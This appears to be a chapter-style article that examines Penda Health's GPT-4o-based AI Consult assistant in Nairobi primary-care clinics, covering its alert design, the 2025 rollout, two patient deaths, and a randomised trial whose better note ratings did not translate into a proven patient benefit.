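Newer evidence on this is limited. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) fitted updates to each user's history, which improved the trade-off on average, but results varied widely between users. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which people often kept trusting an AI after an update made it worse. It also cites a finding that simply telling users about an update can help repair trust after failures.

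A hospital can check compatibility before installing an update by running both versions on the same past cases. Comparing overall scores isn't enough. The newer version of MASAI's software gave its highest score to more of the cancers found at screening, but those totals don't show whether it also missed some that the old version had caught, which its readers would need to know.

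## Fewer errors and patient outcomes in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has studied whether an assistant called AI Consult reduces errors and whether it helps patients. Colonoscopy and breast screening each look for one disease, but primary care covers many kinds of illness. An AI assistant in primary care therefore has many more kinds of error to catch, and it is harder to tell whether catching them helps patients.

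Clinical officers see most of Penda's patients. They train for three years, then do a one-year internship. They diagnose and prescribe on their own, often with no senior colleague to ask.

### From a button to a background check

In the first version, introduced in February 2024, clinicians pressed a button to ask a language model for advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician review of 1,469 visits in which clinicians used this version. The physicians judged 115 of the AI's responses (7.8%) potentially harmful, and 67 of those left at least some trace in the clinician's final notes. In 118 visits, the AI reduced or removed a risk in the clinician's original notes.

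The AI therefore helped more often than it harmed, but clinicians seem to have followed more than half of its harmful advice while correcting only about a fifth of their own risky decisions. The first figure may overstate the AI's influence. In 37 cases, the AI's response was harmful because it left out an important diagnosis, and a clinician who had already missed the same diagnosis would appear from the notes to have followed the AI. Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed by the advice.

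The second version, from January 2025, runs without the clinician pressing a button. Whenever she finishes a part of the record (the complaint, notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and moves on, the software sends what she has written, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, in under three seconds on average.

| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
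| --- | --- | --- |
| Green | No concern | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | A bell that she can open or ignore |
| Red | Possible danger to the patient | A pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing |

A clinician can keep her original decision even after a red pop-up. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a yellow alert received by Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer who thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. The alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high, and she heard a sound that a specialist later traced to a heart defect. She says she would otherwise have sent him home.

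As in the PRAIM safety net, the clinician makes her own decision before seeing the AI's. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes Penda's several attempts to get the timing right. Penda first tried running the check when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then she had often explained her plan, and it was awkward to take it back. Penda added the green tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert was coming.

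Penda sets the threshold for an alert through written instructions and examples for GPT-4o. Missing vital signs, such as temperature, trigger a red alert. Gaps in the patient's history did too at first, but acting on all of those alerts would have required much longer notes than the clinics normally keep, so Penda relaxed the rule to avoid alert fatigue. The effect of rewording the instructions is harder to predict than the effect of changing a numerical cutoff, which Penda could have calculated from past visits. Penda had to try each new wording and see how the alerts changed.

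### The 2025 rollout

Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, it ran the software in "shadow mode", in which GPT-4o checked the records and the system stored its responses without showing them to anyone. This let researchers count the alerts those clinicians would have seen.

Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, but their figures for the two groups add up to 39,579, apparently because two digits were swapped. They had 108 physicians rate the notes from 5,666 of these visits on a five-point scale, and counted the bottom two scores as errors. The physicians didn't know which clinicians had the AI, or that the study was about an AI. The table gives results starting 1 March, after clinicians had a month to get used to the software. The error rates are calculated from the published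 reductions and the number of visits it took to avoid one error.

| Part of the visit | Errors without AI | Errors with AI | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patient's history | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

OpenAI had an interest in a good result. It paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the notes. Seven of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI, and another ten worked for Penda. Blinding the raters helped protect against bias, but an independent trial was still needed.

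The raters also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Agreement between pairs of physicians ranged from 0.22 to 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement tends to hide a difference between two groups, so it is unlikely to have produced the improvement, but it makes the error rates hard to interpret. A finding that more than half of treatment plans contained an error could mean that care was poor or that the raters were strict.

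The improvement came with longer visits. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI and 13.0 minutes without it, a large difference for a busy clinic.

### Alerts left in red

Penda tracked the "left in red" rate to see whether clinicians acted on the alerts. This is the share of visits in which the AI's last response on any part of the record was still red. When a clinician corrects the problem, the software checks again and usually returns yellow or green.

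At the start, the rate was between 35% and 40% in both groups. Visits ended in red about as often when clinicians could see the alerts as when shadow mode hid them, so the alerts were changing very little.

There were several reasons. The software was slow when many clinicians used it at once, and some alerts didn't appear reliably. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) adds that clinicians often ignored red alerts because they didn't realise how important the alerts were.

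Penda made the software faster and began coaching clinicians in March. Managers went through real cases in which a colleague had acted on a red alert, and each clinic had a respected clinician who helped the others. Each clinician in the AI group also saw how their own left-in-red rate compared with their colleagues'. The AI group's rate fell to 20%, while the comparison group's stayed at about 40%.

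The reduction in errors also grew after the first month. In that month, the AI group had only 4% fewer treatment errors and 6% fewer diagnostic errors than the comparison group, and neither difference was statistically significant. Afterward, the reductions were 13% and 16%. Coaching probably explains some of the improvement, and the technical repairs may too, but the margins of error for the two periods overlap.

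Ranking clinicians by how often they get a green tick from an AI is risky, because they can improve their rate by following its bad advice as well as its good advice. The physicians' ratings are somewhat reassuring. They found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the AI's last response on treatment was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. Diagnosis showed a similar pattern, but for tests the colours were unrelated to the error rate. Even for treatment, a green tick is a weak guarantee, since the physicians found errors in a third of the plans that had one.

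The clinicians may also have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the AI's first response on any part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group. It stayed between 45% and 50% in the comparison group, so a change in the software's strictness can't explain the fall. Red responses on treatment alone fell similarly. This is more encouraging than the Norwegian colonoscopy study by Pedersen and colleagues, in which doctors kept almost none of their gain after the AI was removed. One reason may be that AI Consult responds only after clinicians have recorded their own judgment. But some of what clinicians learned may have been how to write notes that avoid red responses, and nobody removed the AI afterwards to see whether the improvement lasted.

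### The two deaths

Staff at Penda filed 12 patient safety reports during the rollout, including two about deaths. Sofi, a doctoral researcher at Virginia Tech, claims in a commentary that "multiple red alerts were ignored" in one of these cases. The details Korom and colleagues give don't establish this.

One of the patients was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate. The AI produced several red alerts recommending closer examination, but the clinician was in the comparison group and couldn't see them. The other patient was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician had AI Consult. It produced red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. This happened early in the first month, when red alerts weren't reliably visible and Penda wasn't yet recording whether clinicians had acknowledged them, so nobody knows whether the clinician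 saw these alerts.

Korom and colleagues judge that correct use of the AI by clinicians could have prevented both deaths. They may be right, but the clinician in the first case had no AI to use, and in the second case the software may have failed to show its warning.

The AI had flagged the problem in six of the 12 reports, but the alerts were hidden in three of those. It missed the problem in three others, including a prescription for a medicine that is unsafe in early pregnancy. In the last three, the notes didn't contain enough information for it to help. This is some evidence that the AI catches dangerous errors people miss, and that people and the AI can miss the same ones. The reports don't show how often both miss an error, because they cover only the cases that staff noticed.

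The study found no clear benefit for patients as a whole. When Penda called eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the comparison group said they weren't feeling better. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 39% of patients answered.

Whether patients sought care elsewhere was a poor guide to the quality of their care. Among patients whose clinician had prescribed an inappropriate medicine, 7.9% sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Some patients may have wanted an antibiotic that their clinician had rightly refused them. An assistant that prevents unnecessary prescriptions could therefore lead more patients to seek care elsewhere.

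### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a more rigorous test of patient outcomes, though with fewer patients, that began four days after the rollout ended. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the research. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

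The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. Researchers called patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events without knowing which group each patient was in.

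| | With AI | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients in the analysis | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

On these raw counts, the odds of treatment failure were about 8% higher with AI. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, they were 23% lower (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

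The two figures can point in opposite directions because the trial randomised clinicians instead of patients, and the groups ended up with patients from different clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at the clinics where the AI group had most of its patients, the AI will look worse than it is. An invented example with two clinics shows how:

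| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

At each clinic, the failure rate is a quarter lower for patients in the AI group. But the AI group has more failures overall, because most of its patients attend the clinic where failure is common. Adjusting the results mainly means comparing patients within the same clinic, which removes this distortion. The adjustment also accounts for differences between officers, so one officer with many failures can't dominate the result.

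The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate of the AI's effect. It still doesn't establish a benefit, because its confidence interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the AI, but they aren't 14 separate confirmations, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

Eight more patients had a treatment failure in the AI group than in the comparison group. NPR reports the result as a "23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant, and readers could easily take this to mean that the AI group had fewer patients with treatment failures.

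The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits, and here the AI group did clearly better. Its odds of a higher rating were 1.74 times as great for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as great for the treatment plan. For example, if half of the diagnoses made without AI met a given standard, about 64% of those made with AI would meet it.

### How clinicians handled the red alerts

The panel reviewed 1,000 of the AI's red alerts from the trial. It judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them, at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%, and neutral in the rest. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinicians' responses unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

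This problem differs from the one in Copenhagen, where most cardiac arrest alerts were false and dispatchers had some reason to wait. The advice in Nairobi was mostly good. But advice can be safe and appropriate without being important, so 91.8% isn't the share of alerts that caught a serious error.

The panel judged 716 of the clinicians' responses to the advice unjustified. Clinicians rejected the advice outright in only 232 cases, so in at least 484 of the unjustified responses they had followed some or all of it. Most of the lost benefit seems to come from clinicians who followed only part of a recommendation.

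Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to follow the alerts because they wanted to know how the AI would perform in ordinary use. The rollout suggests that coaching could have raised compliance. A better model might not have raised it, since most of the advice was already sound. GPT-4o is now well behind the best models, and a newer one might help more by catching errors that GPT-4o missed in visits it marked green.

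### Better ratings without a proven benefit

The researchers' main explanation is that bad outcomes in primary care are too rare for a trial of this size to detect a small effect. They designed the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from on-screen advice. Detecting a smaller effect would take far more patients. The figures below are rough calculations for an 80% chance of a significant result, using the trial's own allowance for similarities among patients seen by the same officer.

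| True effect on a 2% failure rate | Patients needed |
| --- | --- |
| Halved | 7,000 |
| Reduced by 23%, the trial's adjusted estimate | 39,000 |
| Reduced by 13%, like treatment errors in the rollout | 130,000 |

The last row may be the most realistic. If every treatment failure came from a treatment error, and the AI prevented 13% of errors of every kind, failures would fall from 2.0% to about 1.7%. A trial of 9,691 patients was unlikely to detect that difference. Deaths and hospital admissions are rarer still, and Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on them. Bilal Mateen, the senior researcher, told NPR it would need about 139,000.

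Many patients also recover whatever the clinician does, as Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. About 60% of the patients had a fever or infection, and many such illnesses pass without treatment. The rollout's raters found treatment errors in more than half of visits without AI, yet only 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Most of those errors evidently did no visible harm within two weeks. Some could still do harm later, since problems such as untreated high blood pressure rarely cause trouble in 14 days.

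These explanations apply only if care really improved, but the physicians rated notes, and AI Consult can change the notes without changing the care. It flags missing details, and clinicians in the trial could copy its suggestions into the record. If the AI suggested adding advice on when a mother should bring her child back, the note might say the officer gave that advice even if the conversation never took place. By the end of the rollout, the typical note was about 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the comparison group.

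Korom and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the rollout visits, and its ratings showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. The researchers acknowledge that a language model may favour notes written with a language model's help. The physicians might have had a weaker form of the same preference, since a thorough note suggests a careful clinician.

The trial's results for specific conditions strengthen this doubt. Officers with AI were no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure or malnutrition, and no better at prescribing antibiotics or malaria drugs correctly. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so they could have missed a real improvement. But high blood pressure is common, and an AI checking in the background ought to catch it, yet officers with AI newly diagnosed it in slightly fewer eligible adults (4.7%, against 5.5% without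 AI).

The one sign of a real change in clinicians' behaviour was that spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient with AI, while running the model cost about 4 cents. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have chosen cheaper antibiotics, since they prescribed antibiotics to patients with a fever about as often with AI as without it. That would save money but wouldn't necessarily make patients safer.

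The comparison may also have hidden part of the effect. Officers in the two groups worked in the same clinics and could learn from one another. Some officers in the group without AI may have used it during the rollout only days earlier and kept habits they learned from it. Penda's clinics were also better run than many, with regular audits and feedback, which left less room for improvement.

AI Consult probably improved decisions somewhat, though less than the ratings suggest, and few of the errors it prevented would probably have led to a treatment failure within two weeks. The data are also consistent with no benefit to patients. Agweyu and colleagues say that large effects are unlikely. This is true in absolute terms because so few treatments failed, but their confidence interval includes a relative reduction in treatment failures of more than 40%.

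A future study could distinguish better care from better notes by relying less on what clinicians write and more on pharmacy and laboratory records, which show the medicines and tests patients received. Researchers could also focus on patients at higher risk, such as infants with low oxygen. Bad outcomes are more common in these patients, so a trial would need fewer of them.

### Looking for rare harms

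Agweyu and colleagues call the AI "safe" in the trial's summary because the panel linked none of the 33 deaths and hospital admissions during the study to it. But they warn in their discussion that the trial was too small to detect rare, severe harms.

A study of this size could have missed rare harms. If none of n patients suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 ÷ n. With 4,693 patients in the AI group, that is about 1 in 1,600. Penda has around 400,000 visits a year, so an assistant could seriously harm 250 patients a year without any such harm appearing in the study. Nothing suggests that AI Consult does this, and it could be preventing more harm than it causes. The comparison of deaths and admissions is too imprecise to tell, since its confidence interval runs from a 70% reduction in the odds to almost a doubling.

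The rule also depends on reviewers recognising harm caused by the AI. They could probably trace a dangerous drug to a bad recommendation, but they would find it much harder to show that a clinician stopped looking for a serious illness because she saw a green tick.

Penda could look for such harms without enrolling 100,000 patients. The panel found 42 red alerts with unsafe or inappropriate advice among the 1,000 it reviewed. Following up those patients would show how often clinicians acted on the advice and what happened next. To study false reassurance, reviewers could check a random sample of visits marked green for serious problems that both the clinician and the AI had missed. Comparing that sample with visits that were green in shadow mode would show whether clinicians miss more when they can see the tick.
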